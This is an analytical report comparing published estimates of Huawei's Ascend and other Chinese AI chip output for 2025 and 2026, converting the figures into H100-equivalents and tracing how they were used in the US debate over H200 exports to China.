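| 200,000 or fewer | June 2025 | Kessler (Bloomberg Law) | Not disclosed | Ascends Huawei could make |
| 300,000 to 400,000 | By December 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans (McGuire) | Company plan | AI chips |
| About 300,000 910Cs; up to 1 million dies | September 2025 | Anonymous sources (Gulf News) | Company plan | One product; dies for the whole Ascend line, including inventory |
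| 805,000 | September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Model of dies and memory | Units shipped, including foreign parts |
| 800,000 | 2026 | Epoch AI | Production estimate | Units made, including foreign parts |
| **For 2026** | | | | |
| 250,000 to 300,000 | September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Forecast of CXMT's output | 910Cs with Chinese HBM |
| 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a successor; up to 1.6 million dies | September 2025 | Anonymous sources (Gulf News) | Company plan | Units of two products; dies, including inventory |
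| 1 million or 2 million | December 2025 | McGuire | Assumed scenarios | Half 910Cs, half 950s |
| 1.5 million | 2026 | Epoch AI | Memory supply, plus Huawei's target for the 950PR | All Ascends |
| 1.5 million | 2026 | Wall Street Journal (Epoch AI) | Huawei's own expectation | Units to be shipped |

The agreement between the two figures of 1.5 million is weaker evidence than it seems. The Wall Street Journal's figure is what Huawei expected to ship, and half of Epoch AI's figure is a production target reported for Huawei. If Huawei was too optimistic about the 950PR, both totals are too high.

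McGuire's figure of 2 million is a deliberately aggressive scenario, chosen to test whether Huawei could compete with Nvidia even at that volume. The matching scenario for 2025 was 800,000 units, which McGuire described as double the highest public estimates. But SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier, and Epoch AI later adopted 800,000 as its estimate.

### Why the totals are so far apart

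Counting dies as chips produces some of the largest apparent disagreements. The 1.6 million dies in Bloomberg's 2026 report are enough for 700,000 processors: 600,000 with two dies each and 100,000 with four. Mistaking the dies for processors would make Bloomberg's figure appear close to Epoch AI's 1.5 million, although 700,000 is less than half of that. Bloomberg's sources expected the four-die chip in late 2026, when Huawei also planned to release the 950DT, but Epoch AI believes the 950DT has only two dies.

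McGuire's summary of SemiAnalysis may contain a similar mix-up. It says the firm's 2025 estimate was as many as 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. In its September article, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make almost 2.5 million dies, enough for nearly 1.5 million *processors*. Its figure of 250,000 to 300,000 finished units was for 2026. McGuire could instead have been using an older SemiAnalysis estimate.

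Confusing capacity with output can cause even larger errors. SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 5 million 910Cs for 2026 assumes unlimited memory, and is over 15 times the number the firm forecasts could be made with Chinese memory alone.

Estimates also differ in whether they include foreign parts. SemiAnalysis counts processors with dies from either TSMC or SMIC. Kessler's published remarks don't make clear whether the 200,000 covered everything Huawei could finish or only what Chinese factories could supply. JP Morgan forecast roughly 625,000 Chinese-made dies for 2025, enough for 250,000 working 910Cs, so a count based only on SMIC's dies could have been close to Kessler's number.

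Another possible explanation is that Kessler's figure covered only planned sales to customers. By September 2025, Huawei had told customers that it could sell them 200,000 units of the 910C by the end of the year, according to Gulf News. It reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. An official who knew only about the sales would have missed a third of the planned production. Nobody has shown that Kessler's figure came from the sales plan, and Huawei may have given customers the 200,000 figure only after the June hearing.

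Some of the disagreement remains after all these adjustments. For the 910C alone, Bloomberg's sources gave about 300,000 units and SemiAnalysis gave 653,000 for the same year. Both figures count finished processors and allow foreign parts, so at least one must be badly wrong. Estimates for 2024 also differ. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a report of 200,000 units of the 910B, while SemiAnalysis gave 507,000 Ascends of all types.

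### From units to computing power

A 950 and a 910C each count as one unit, but the 910C is faster. To add them together, Epoch AI compares each chip's rated speed with that of Nvidia's H100:

> H100-equivalents = units × (rated speed of the chip ÷ rated speed of the H100)

The H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The 950 can do about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as roughly 0.5 of an H100. The 910C has no built-in support for this 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits. There the 910C does about 800 trillion operations per second and the H100 does 989 trillion, so the 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100.

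| Product | Units | H100-equivalents each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.8 | 344,000 |
| 950PR and 950DT | 1,070,000 | 0.5 | 535,000 |
| All Ascends, 2026 | 1,500,000 | | about 880,000 |

SemiAnalysis's mix of Ascend chips for 2025 comes to about 580,000 H100-equivalents if a 910B counts as half a 910C. The number of Ascend chips would grow by almost 90 percent in 2026, but their total computing power would grow by only about 50 percent because Huawei is moving from the 910C to a slower chip.

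The 910C scores lower when a model can be trained or run with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of an H100 but not of a 910C. For that work, a 910C is worth only 0.4 of an H100, and the 2026 total falls to about 710,000 H100 equivalents.

### The lower estimate from the Institute for Progress

IFP estimates that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. The B300 is a much faster Nvidia chip than the H100. IFP puts total US production for 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or 26.1 million H100-equivalents, so one B300 counts as about 3.8 H100s. Its range for Huawei is therefore about 235,000 to 606,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's 880,000.

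The low end of the range, 62,000 B300-equivalents, comes from SemiAnalysis. IFP values a 910C at about 0.2 of a B300, so the low end is about 310,000 910Cs, close to the number SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could build with Chinese memory. The high end, 160,000 B300-equivalents, comes from Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies, with each die valued at 0.1 of a B300.

The 950PR accounts for most of the remaining difference:

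| What is included | H100-equivalents | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| All of Epoch AI's estimate | 880,000 | 232,000 |
| Everything except the 950PR | 504,000 | 133,000 |
| Only the 950DTs with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 32,000 |

Epoch AI's estimate falls within IFP's October 2025 range if the 950PR is excluded. The SemiAnalysis forecast behind the low end of that range assumed that Huawei would have to use HBM, and the plan Bloomberg reported did not list a separate chip with slower memory.

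Eight months later, in June 2026, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, cited the range to the Senate Banking Committee as evidence that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power as the United States (Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*). He also told the committee that the 950PR had been on the market for three months. With Epoch AI's figure for Huawei and IFP's for the United States, the share would be 3.4 percent.

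### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total, or 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, so most of the gap comes from Nvidia's chips being faster.

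The percentage also depends on estimates of Nvidia's production, which vary a lot. IFP's figure for Nvidia alone is 4.34 million B300-equivalents, or about 16 million H100-equivalents, which would raise Huawei's share to 5.4 percent. McGuire puts Huawei at about 4 percent of Nvidia's output in the 2-million-unit scenario. Those units would be worth about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which implies a forecast of around 33 million for Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei would be 2.7 percent of that. Huawei is far behind by any of these measures, but a change from 3 to 5 percent between two reports shouldn't be read as growth.

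Huawei comes closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in computing speed. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its memory, and it often limits how fast a model can generate text. Epoch AI makes this comparison only for the 240,000 units of the 950DT with Chinese HBM, which together have about 0.5 percent of the computing speed of Nvidia's 2026 output but 1.4 percent of its bandwidth.

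All 1.5 million Ascends together have about four times the bandwidth of the 240,000, counting 3.2 terabytes per second for each 910C, 1.6 for each 950PR and 4 for each 950DT. Huawei's total would then be between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's. The older 910C contributes the most to this total, and Huawei can't build many more 910Cs without foreign memory.

### What rated speed leaves out

A chip's rated speed assumes that its arithmetic circuits are always busy. In practice they often wait for data or for other chips, and how long they wait depends heavily on software. The 910C's rated speed is about 80 percent of an H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performs about 60 percent as well, according to McGuire. If the 950 falls short of its rated speed by the same proportion, the 880,000 H100-equivalents would do the work of about 660,000 real H100s. Nobody has published a comparable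 measurement for the 950, which Huawei designed to be easier to program.

Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for a model called R2 on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site. In September 2026 Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm, said that new programming languages had been closing the gap over the previous 18 months, according to 虎嗅网's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). Liao has an obvious interest in saying so, but Chinese developers have more reason than before to make their software work on Ascends.

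Failures matter more in large systems because if one chip or optical link breaks during a training run, thousands of chips may have to stop and restart from a saved point. IFP considers Huawei's software prone to malfunctions that are hard to fix, particularly in large clusters. But Huawei links more chips into a single fast network than Nvidia does, which can partly make up for each chip's weakness. Epoch AI thinks there isn't enough evidence from real workloads to say how much.

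The 950 also comes in versions with fewer cores, so counting every one as half an H100 may overstate the total even on paper.

### Cambricon and the other Chinese designers

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates that the other Chinese designers together produced half as much computing power as Huawei in 2025, according to IFP. If the same proportion holds in 2026, they would add 440,000 H100-equivalents to the 880,000 that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei, bringing China's total to about 1.3 million. That is a little under 6 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia.

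Cambricon has the most ambitious published target, 500,000 AI chips in 2026. If each chip has one die as large as the 910B's and 20 percent of the dies work, Cambricon would need about 2,600 wafers a month from SMIC. That is a small part of SMIC's estimated capacity, but JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get only 300,000 to 350,000 large dies that year.

Cambricon also needs memory. If 80 percent of the 13 million stockpiled stacks went to Huawei, everyone else got 2.6 million. With four stacks per chip, as in a 910B, and one package in five failing, that would be enough for 520,000 chips. Cambricon could meet its target from the old stockpile only if it owned nearly all of the memory that Huawei didn't and had used hardly any before 2026. New Chinese HBM wouldn't add much. Epoch AI leaves a quarter of CXMT's output for other designers, which would supply only about 70,000 chips with four stacks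 each. Unless Cambricon has found another source of memory or its chips need less of it, it will probably miss the target.

Alibaba's T-Head may soon produce more chips than Cambricon. A supply-chain source in *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Economic Observer, expects Huawei to account for most deliveries of Chinese AI chips in 2027 and T-Head to come second, with many companies sharing the rest. Alibaba's chief executive said in November 2026 that it was already training its next model on T-Head's chips. Neither statement includes a number of units, and no public count for T-Head is comparable to those for Huawei.

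### How much of the output is really Chinese

Market-share figures usually count a chip as domestic if a Chinese company designed it. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast that counts chips this way. By this definition, a 910C with TSMC dies and Korean memory would count as fully domestic, although China could not have made it alone.

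Other designers depend on foreign factories too. After new US rules on chip manufacturing took effect on 19 November 2026, shares in Enflame, a Chinese AI chip designer, fell 20 percent in one day. Shares in two competitors, MetaX and Moore Threads, fell 15 and 8 percent. Enflame said its production was normal. The fall in its shares reflects investors' fears and doesn't establish where its dies were made. However, the Economic Observer's source said that the smaller designers' deliveries depend on their reserves from both Chinese and overseas manufacturers. The source thought MetaX's C600 series was fairly safe because the company had nearly completed a Chinese production chain for it.

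Huawei's domestic share in 2025 was close to zero if both logic and memory must be Chinese. The 40,000 memory stacks projected for CXMT could have supplied only about half a percent of the Ascends shipped that year.

For 2026 the answer depends mostly on the 950PR:

| What counts as domestic | Units | Share of units | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DTs with HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 16 percent | 14 percent |
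| The same, plus all 950PRs | 990,000 | 66 percent | 56 percent |

Both rows assume that SMIC makes every logic die in the 950, but there is no published physical evidence of this. The second row also assumes that the 950PR's memory is Chinese, although Huawei has not said who makes it.

Even the 16 percent may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that, as of late November 2026, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If that is right, CXMT and XMC can't have supplied the HBM for 240,000 units of the 950DT this year. Either Huawei made far fewer units, or some of their memory came from somewhere else, possibly abroad.

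All-Chinese processors would still depend on imported machines, because SMIC prints its wafers with Dutch lithography equipment and CXMT has bought tools from American and Japanese suppliers. China can keep using the machines it already has, so a new export ban would affect these processors more slowly than it would affect a 910C that needs Korean memory.

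## Testing how far an estimate can be trusted

Nobody has publicly checked an estimate of total Ascend production against Huawei's own records. The closest test is the market research firm IDC's count of shipments within China. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025.

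### How the forecasts have done

The table subtracts IDC's half-year counts from forecasts for the whole year.

| Forecast | Units for the year | Left for July to December |
|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | |
| Kessler | 200,000 | None, already exceeded |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans (McGuire) | 300,000 to 400,000 | Less than 100,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | About 500,000 |
| **2026** | | |
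| SemiAnalysis, Chinese memory only | 250,000 to 300,000 | None, already exceeded |
| Anonymous sources (Gulf News) | 700,000 | 128,000 |
| McGuire, middle scenario | 1 million | 428,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 928,000 |

Kessler gave the figure of 200,000 on 12 June 2025, so Huawei passed it within three weeks of the hearing, if it hadn't already. The figure could still be right if it covered only what Chinese factories could supply. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 looks much more accurate, because a second-half total of about 500,000 would fall between the two half-years that IDC counted.

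SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 was less accurate. It predicted that China would make fewer Ascends than in 2025 unless the country smuggled in memory, but Huawei shipped almost twice as many in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Some of those may have been left over from 2025 production. SemiAnalysis also didn't foresee a large-volume Ascend with slower memory.

IDC's count is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's memory estimate. Epoch AI thinks Huawei had enough foreign HBM for 430,000 more 910Cs in all of 2026. If Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators by June, at least 142,000 must have been other chips or made earlier. They could have been 950PRs, but Eric Xu said in September that there weren't many of those on the market. Huawei may have had more foreign memory than Epoch AI estimates, or IDC may count smaller Ascend products that the production models leave out.

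IDC also credits Nvidia with 678,000 accelerators in China in the same six months, or 34 percent of the market. Yet Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware. IDC doesn't say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300. If it counted smuggled chips, both accounts could be true, but part of its data would then cover a trade that sellers try to hide.

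The count also doesn't clearly support Huawei's claim to have overtaken Nvidia. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) still puts Nvidia ahead, but Xu made the claim in September, so Huawei could have passed Nvidia after June. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged that data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect.

Other forecasts have had mixed results. TrendForce projected in December 2025 that domestic suppliers would win about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. IDC gives shares for five Chinese companies, which total 47 percent. Cambricon had 5 percent of a market of about 2 million units, or roughly 100,000 chips. At that pace, it would miss both its own target of 500,000 for the year and JP Morgan's forecast of 300,000 to 350,000.

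### Tracing the numbers to their sources

Agreement between two estimates means little if both use the same data. Much of Epoch AI's total for 2026 is based on SemiAnalysis's numbers, so it isn't a fully independent check on SemiAnalysis's work.

| Part of Epoch AI's 2026 total | Units | Where the main number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | A Huawei shipping target reported in the press |
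| 910C with stockpiled memory | 280,000 | 13 million HBM stacks, the total SemiAnalysis published |
| 950DT with Chinese memory | 240,000 | SemiAnalysis's estimate of CXMT's wafer starts |
| 910C and 950DT, thanks to smuggled memory | 230,000 | Revenue of two distributors that SemiAnalysis had accused |

If SemiAnalysis miscounted the stockpile, Epoch AI's estimate would be wrong too.

Policymakers often get the same data third-hand. Feith gave the Senate Banking Committee production figures from the Institute for Progress and a comparison of chip performance from McGuire, and both publications rely partly on SemiAnalysis. Checking the testimony against them would show that it matches, but would reveal very little about whether the production figures are right.

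Nearly all the public totals for Huawei come from SemiAnalysis, bank analysts, US officials who gave no method, or people who described Huawei's plans to reporters. IEEE ComSoc, an engineering society whose technology blog carried Bloomberg's report, notes that even Huawei's own projections for 2025 and 2026 include dies in inventory and depend on internal estimates of yield, the share of dies that work.

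Epoch AI has one check on the stockpile that doesn't start from the 13 million stacks, a separate dataset that compares the world's HBM supply with the amount used in known AI chips. The share of supply that those chips don't account for rose to about 38 percent in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling. This supports the reported timing of the purchases but is weaker evidence of their size, because any error in the supply figures or the chip counts also changes that share.

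### Figures that change in the retelling

Some numbers are misreported even when the original source was right. McGuire, for example, credited SemiAnalysis with a forecast of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which is close to what its September article gives for 2026. SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025 was 805,000. Without it, McGuire's scenario of 800,000 looked very aggressive. The main conclusion hardly changes, though, because McGuire calculates that even 800,000 units would amount to about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power that year.

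The Wire China, a news magazine, attributes the 200,000 figure to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, while Bloomberg Law attributes it to Kessler. Both men may have used it. The magazine also describes Huawei's stockpile from TSMC as 2 to 3 million "AI chips", but they were dies.

A letter from the House Select Committee on China has a more serious problem. The committee writes that Huawei announced a chip called the 910D in July 2025, and calls this chip's lower capability a "tacit admission" that Chinese factories can't match the 910C. Its source is an article on the financial site AInvest, but the roadmap Huawei published that September goes from the 910C to the 950, with no 910D. The committee could have made much the same argument using the 950, which Huawei did announce and which is also slower than the 910C.

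A reader can catch most such errors by looking up the original and checking the year, whether it counts dies or processors, and any condition on the number. People summarising a forecast can easily leave out a condition such as "with Chinese memory only".

### The same estimates for and against selling the H200

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip far more powerful than any the United States had approved for export there. Supporters and opponents of the decision both relied on published estimates of Huawei's production, often the same ones.

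Nvidia warned the US government in a report that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". The Wire China reviewed the report and found no new modelling of Huawei's capabilities. Nvidia cited CSIS, SemiAnalysis, Bernstein, Morgan Stanley and Reuters. It estimated that Huawei sold 200,000 to 450,000 AI chips in 2024 and would sell 1 million in 2025.

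McGuire and the House committee used SemiAnalysis's work to argue against the sales. They emphasised the memory shortage, the foreign parts in the 910C and the low performance of each chip. Nvidia emphasised the number of chips and didn't mention the difference in performance. Nvidia's figure for 2025 was only 25 percent above McGuire's aggressive scenario, but the two sides disagreed about whether a million Ascends would make Huawei a serious rival. Lennart Heim told The Wire China that even 2 to 3 million chips would be tiny next to US production, which Heim put at the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs for 2025 and 2026 together.

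Government officials also used very different numbers at different times. In June 2025 Kessler cited 200,000 Ascends a year to show Congress that export controls were limiting Huawei. By December, according to Tom's Hardware, officials had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, which helped justify the H200 sales. Huawei reportedly planned at the time to make 600,000.

The administration hasn't published the analysis behind "a few million", and the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked for a briefing on it. The figure doesn't fit what outsiders know about China's memory supply. Even 2 million 910Cs would need about 20 million HBM stacks if one package in five failed, but China's stockpile was about 13 million. Officials may have relied on a capacity estimate like SemiAnalysis's 5 million, which assumed unlimited memory.

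Nvidia gains if Washington thinks Huawei will take any market Nvidia has to leave. Officials want the evidence to support their policy. SemiAnalysis sells data about the chip industry and campaigns for tighter controls on memory. McGuire helped design the US chip controls as a national security official.

Huawei may gain from making both its yields and its production totals look high to customers and low to US regulators. In June 2025 Chinese state media quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated the company's chip achievements. The House committee cites Reuters' article about this remark to support its claim that Huawei was "quick to argue" that the 910C rivals Nvidia's chips, even though the remark played down Huawei's chips.

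None of this proves that a particular number is wrong. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. One example is Huawei's statement that supply can't keep up with demand, which *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) calls a "candid admission." A company trying to win customers from Nvidia would rather promise prompt delivery, although telling buyers about a shortage can encourage them to order early.

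### How errors combine

An estimate of production multiplies several uncertain numbers together. Suppose there are five: SMIC's wafer capacity, Ascend's share of it, line yield, die yield and packaging yield. Suppose also that each could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. If all five are wrong in the same direction, the errors multiply:

> 1.5^5 = 7.6

If they are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors grows with the square root of their number:

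> 1.5^√5 = 2.5

An estimate of 1 million units would then range from about 400,000 to 2.5 million. Most published totals for 2025 and 2026 would fall within that range.

Errors from the same source are not independent. If an analyst takes three of the five inputs from one optimistic insider, all three are probably too high. The table shows how quickly the range widens.

| Inputs that err together | Combined factor | Range around 1 million units |
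|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 400,000 to 2.5 million |
| Two | 2.9 | 340,000 to 2.9 million |
| Three | 3.8 | 260,000 to 3.8 million |
| Four | 5.3 | 190,000 to 5.3 million |
| All five | 7.6 | 130,000 to 7.6 million |

Computer simulation doesn't remove this problem. Epoch AI calculates the 90 percent intervals in its component dataset from 10,000 random draws. Such a simulation correctly combines the ranges the analyst enters, but more draws won't reveal whether a source misled the analyst about one of them.

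Memory limits can also bias an estimate upwards. Suppose an analyst's best guess is that Huawei has enough dies for about 1 million processors and enough memory for about 1 million, but the true figure for each is equally likely to be 670,000 or 1.5 million. Huawei can make 1.5 million only if both figures are high, which happens one time in four. Otherwise it makes 670,000. The average is about 875,000, so using the best guesses, which gives 1 million, overestimates production.

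### Why the comparison with Nvidia is sturdier

An estimate of Huawei's output can be too inaccurate to be much use as a unit count and still show that Huawei is well behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, which is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. If the Huawei figure is off by up to a factor of 2.5 in either direction, its output is between 1.5 and 9.6 percent of Nvidia's. If the figure is 7.6 times too low, its output is 29 percent of Nvidia's.

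The conclusion holds because the gap is so large. Ratios aren't generally more accurate than counts, and an error in Nvidia's figure affects the share too, but analysts know more about Nvidia than about Huawei. Epoch AI writes in the notes to its database of AI chip sales that Nvidia has made the most informative disclosures of any company it tracks. Epoch estimates Nvidia's sales from published revenue and has no comparable data for Huawei.

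Some errors also cancel in a ratio. When Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, it takes wafer figures for both from SemiAnalysis. The ratio would stay the same if SemiAnalysis overestimated everyone's HBM wafers by 30 percent, but it would be off by the full amount if only the CXMT figure was wrong.

A low share can also distract from a large absolute number. McGuire estimates that the largest AI data centre operating in late 2025 held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have roughly the same computing speed as H100s. Epoch AI's 880,000 would be enough on paper for three data centres of that size. To judge whether a Chinese company could train one very large model, a reader needs the unit count, and the comparison with Nvidia won't help much.

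### What other evidence can confirm

SMIC's accounts can rule out extreme claims about wafer output, even though they don't mention Ascend. At CSET's 2020 price of $9,350 for a 7-nanometre wafer, 50,000 wafers a month would bring in about $1.4 billion a quarter, nearly half of SMIC's record $3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Selling 100,000 a month would leave almost no revenue for the rest of its business. If SMIC charges more than CSET's price, as reports of a premium suggest, the maximum plausible output is lower. Even sales of 50,000 wafers a month would then look high, so some of the capacity in SemiAnalysis's series may have been idle or still starting up.

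Memory makers' filings provide a similar check. CXMT's filings rule out the company having secretly supplied large amounts of HBM in 2025, unless it left the sales out of its accounts, but they can't confirm a forecast for 2026.

Cambricon is listed in Shanghai, so it has to report revenue. Dividing that revenue by a typical price per chip gives a rough unit count to compare with the 100,000 implied by IDC's market share. A sudden rise in inventory or in advance payments to suppliers would be a sign of future production. Huawei is unlisted and reports much less, and the $12 billion in AI chip revenue attributed to it for 2026 is an expected figure.

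Equipment makers' results are harder to interpret. Besi, a Dutch company, leads the market for machines that bond one die directly on top of another. According to Epoch AI, China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. The buyers may include Huawei's packaging partners. But Huawei doesn't plan to stack the logic in its Ascend chips until 2030, so the machines could be for phone chips or memory.

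Public tenders can confirm that a product is on sale, what it costs and how many a particular buyer ordered. State-owned companies publish tender notices more often than private internet firms do, so a total based on these notices would miss a large part of the market. A winning bid also doesn't show that the order was delivered, and Huawei has delivered late before.

Known clusters give a minimum for the number of chips Huawei has shipped. Huawei's roughly 700 new SuperPoDs in the year to September 2026 would contain about 270,000 910Cs. If SemiAnalysis is right about 2025, Huawei shipped more than a million Ascends between July 2025 and June 2026, about four times as many. The rest would have to be in smaller servers, in Huawei's own data centres or in clusters that nobody has announced.

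Chinese AI companies' complaints confirm a shortage. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called limited computing resources "the most severe problem". DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem and that the obstacle was the ban on advanced chips. Both men were talking about computing in general. Companies can be short of chips even while Huawei's output doubles, if their needs grow faster. A company that wants US controls lifted also has a reason to complain.

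The complaints are also hard to use as evidence because Chinese companies get chips from other sources. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the flow of smuggled chips slowed, companies would complain more even if Huawei's production hadn't changed.

The House committee cites a more specific report from the Wall Street Journal that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity, which suggests that 7-nanometre wafers were scarce in November 2025. But the government was giving Huawei priority, so the shortage may have affected Cambricon and other designers more than Ascend.

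### Hidden supply and late discovery

Huawei has used shell companies to get dies, and SemiAnalysis believes it runs factories through other shell companies. Feith refers to dozens of plants that reportedly make restricted chips for Huawei. Even a die that reaches a laboratory may not have a marking that identifies its factory. Outsiders have discovered several hidden sources, but usually long after the parts began shipping.

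| What outsiders discovered | When it began | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC die in the 910B | August 2023 or earlier | October 2024 | At least 14 months |
| TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C | 2025 | October 2025 | Up to 9 months |
| Alleged memory sales through CoAsia and Faraday | Early 2025 | April 2025 | About 3 months |
| Value of Applied Materials' illegal exports | 2021 | February 2026 | At least 4 years |

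These are only the cases that were discovered, so the average delay for all hidden supply is probably longer. Huawei introduced the 950PR in March 2026, and nearly nine months later there appears to be no published teardown.

Manufacturing adds another delay. JP Morgan analysts quoted by 3DTested estimate that SMIC takes six months to turn a wafer into finished chips, and that packaging and assembly take another two. A lab that opened a processor 14 months after it left the factory would be examining silicon that SMIC had started making nearly two years earlier. Huawei's half-yearly shipments almost doubled between 2025 and 2026, so evidence that old can come from a much smaller operation than the current one.

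JP Morgan's unit forecasts also count chips at the wafer stage. Some of the dies it assigns to 2026 won't be in finished processors until 2027. Comparing the forecast with shipments in the same calendar year would make it look too high.

Hidden supply can make an estimate too low or too high, depending on what the analyst wants to measure. If Huawei secretly obtains TSMC dies or Korean memory, outsiders will probably underestimate how many processors it can build. But they may overestimate what Chinese factories can do, by crediting SMIC with dies it never made. Many observers made that mistake with the 910B before October 2024.

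The low estimates of total output have been less accurate so far. IDC's counts exceeded both Kessler's figure for 2025 and SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. Analysts can count only the routes they know about, and Huawei can change its designs, as it did by giving the 950PR slower memory. Company targets, such as the 750,000 for the 950PR, and estimates that treat capacity as output are more likely to be too high.

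For a US official who fears that China has more computing power than it appears to, the sensible worst case is well above the central estimate, but it still has limits. If Huawei had enough memory for every logic die SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could supply in 2026, it could build about 5 million 910Cs, equal to roughly 4 million H100s or 17 percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia. That would take about 50 million HBM stacks, nearly four times China's stockpile. Hiding purchases on that scale would be much harder than hiding the Sophgo order, because three companies make nearly all the world's HBM.

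However, a high estimate isn't always the cautious choice. In the H200 decision, officials used a high estimate of Huawei's output as a reason to sell China more chips. If that estimate was too high, the sales would give China computing power it couldn't have produced itself. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. According to Feith, China had not received any H200s as of April 2026.
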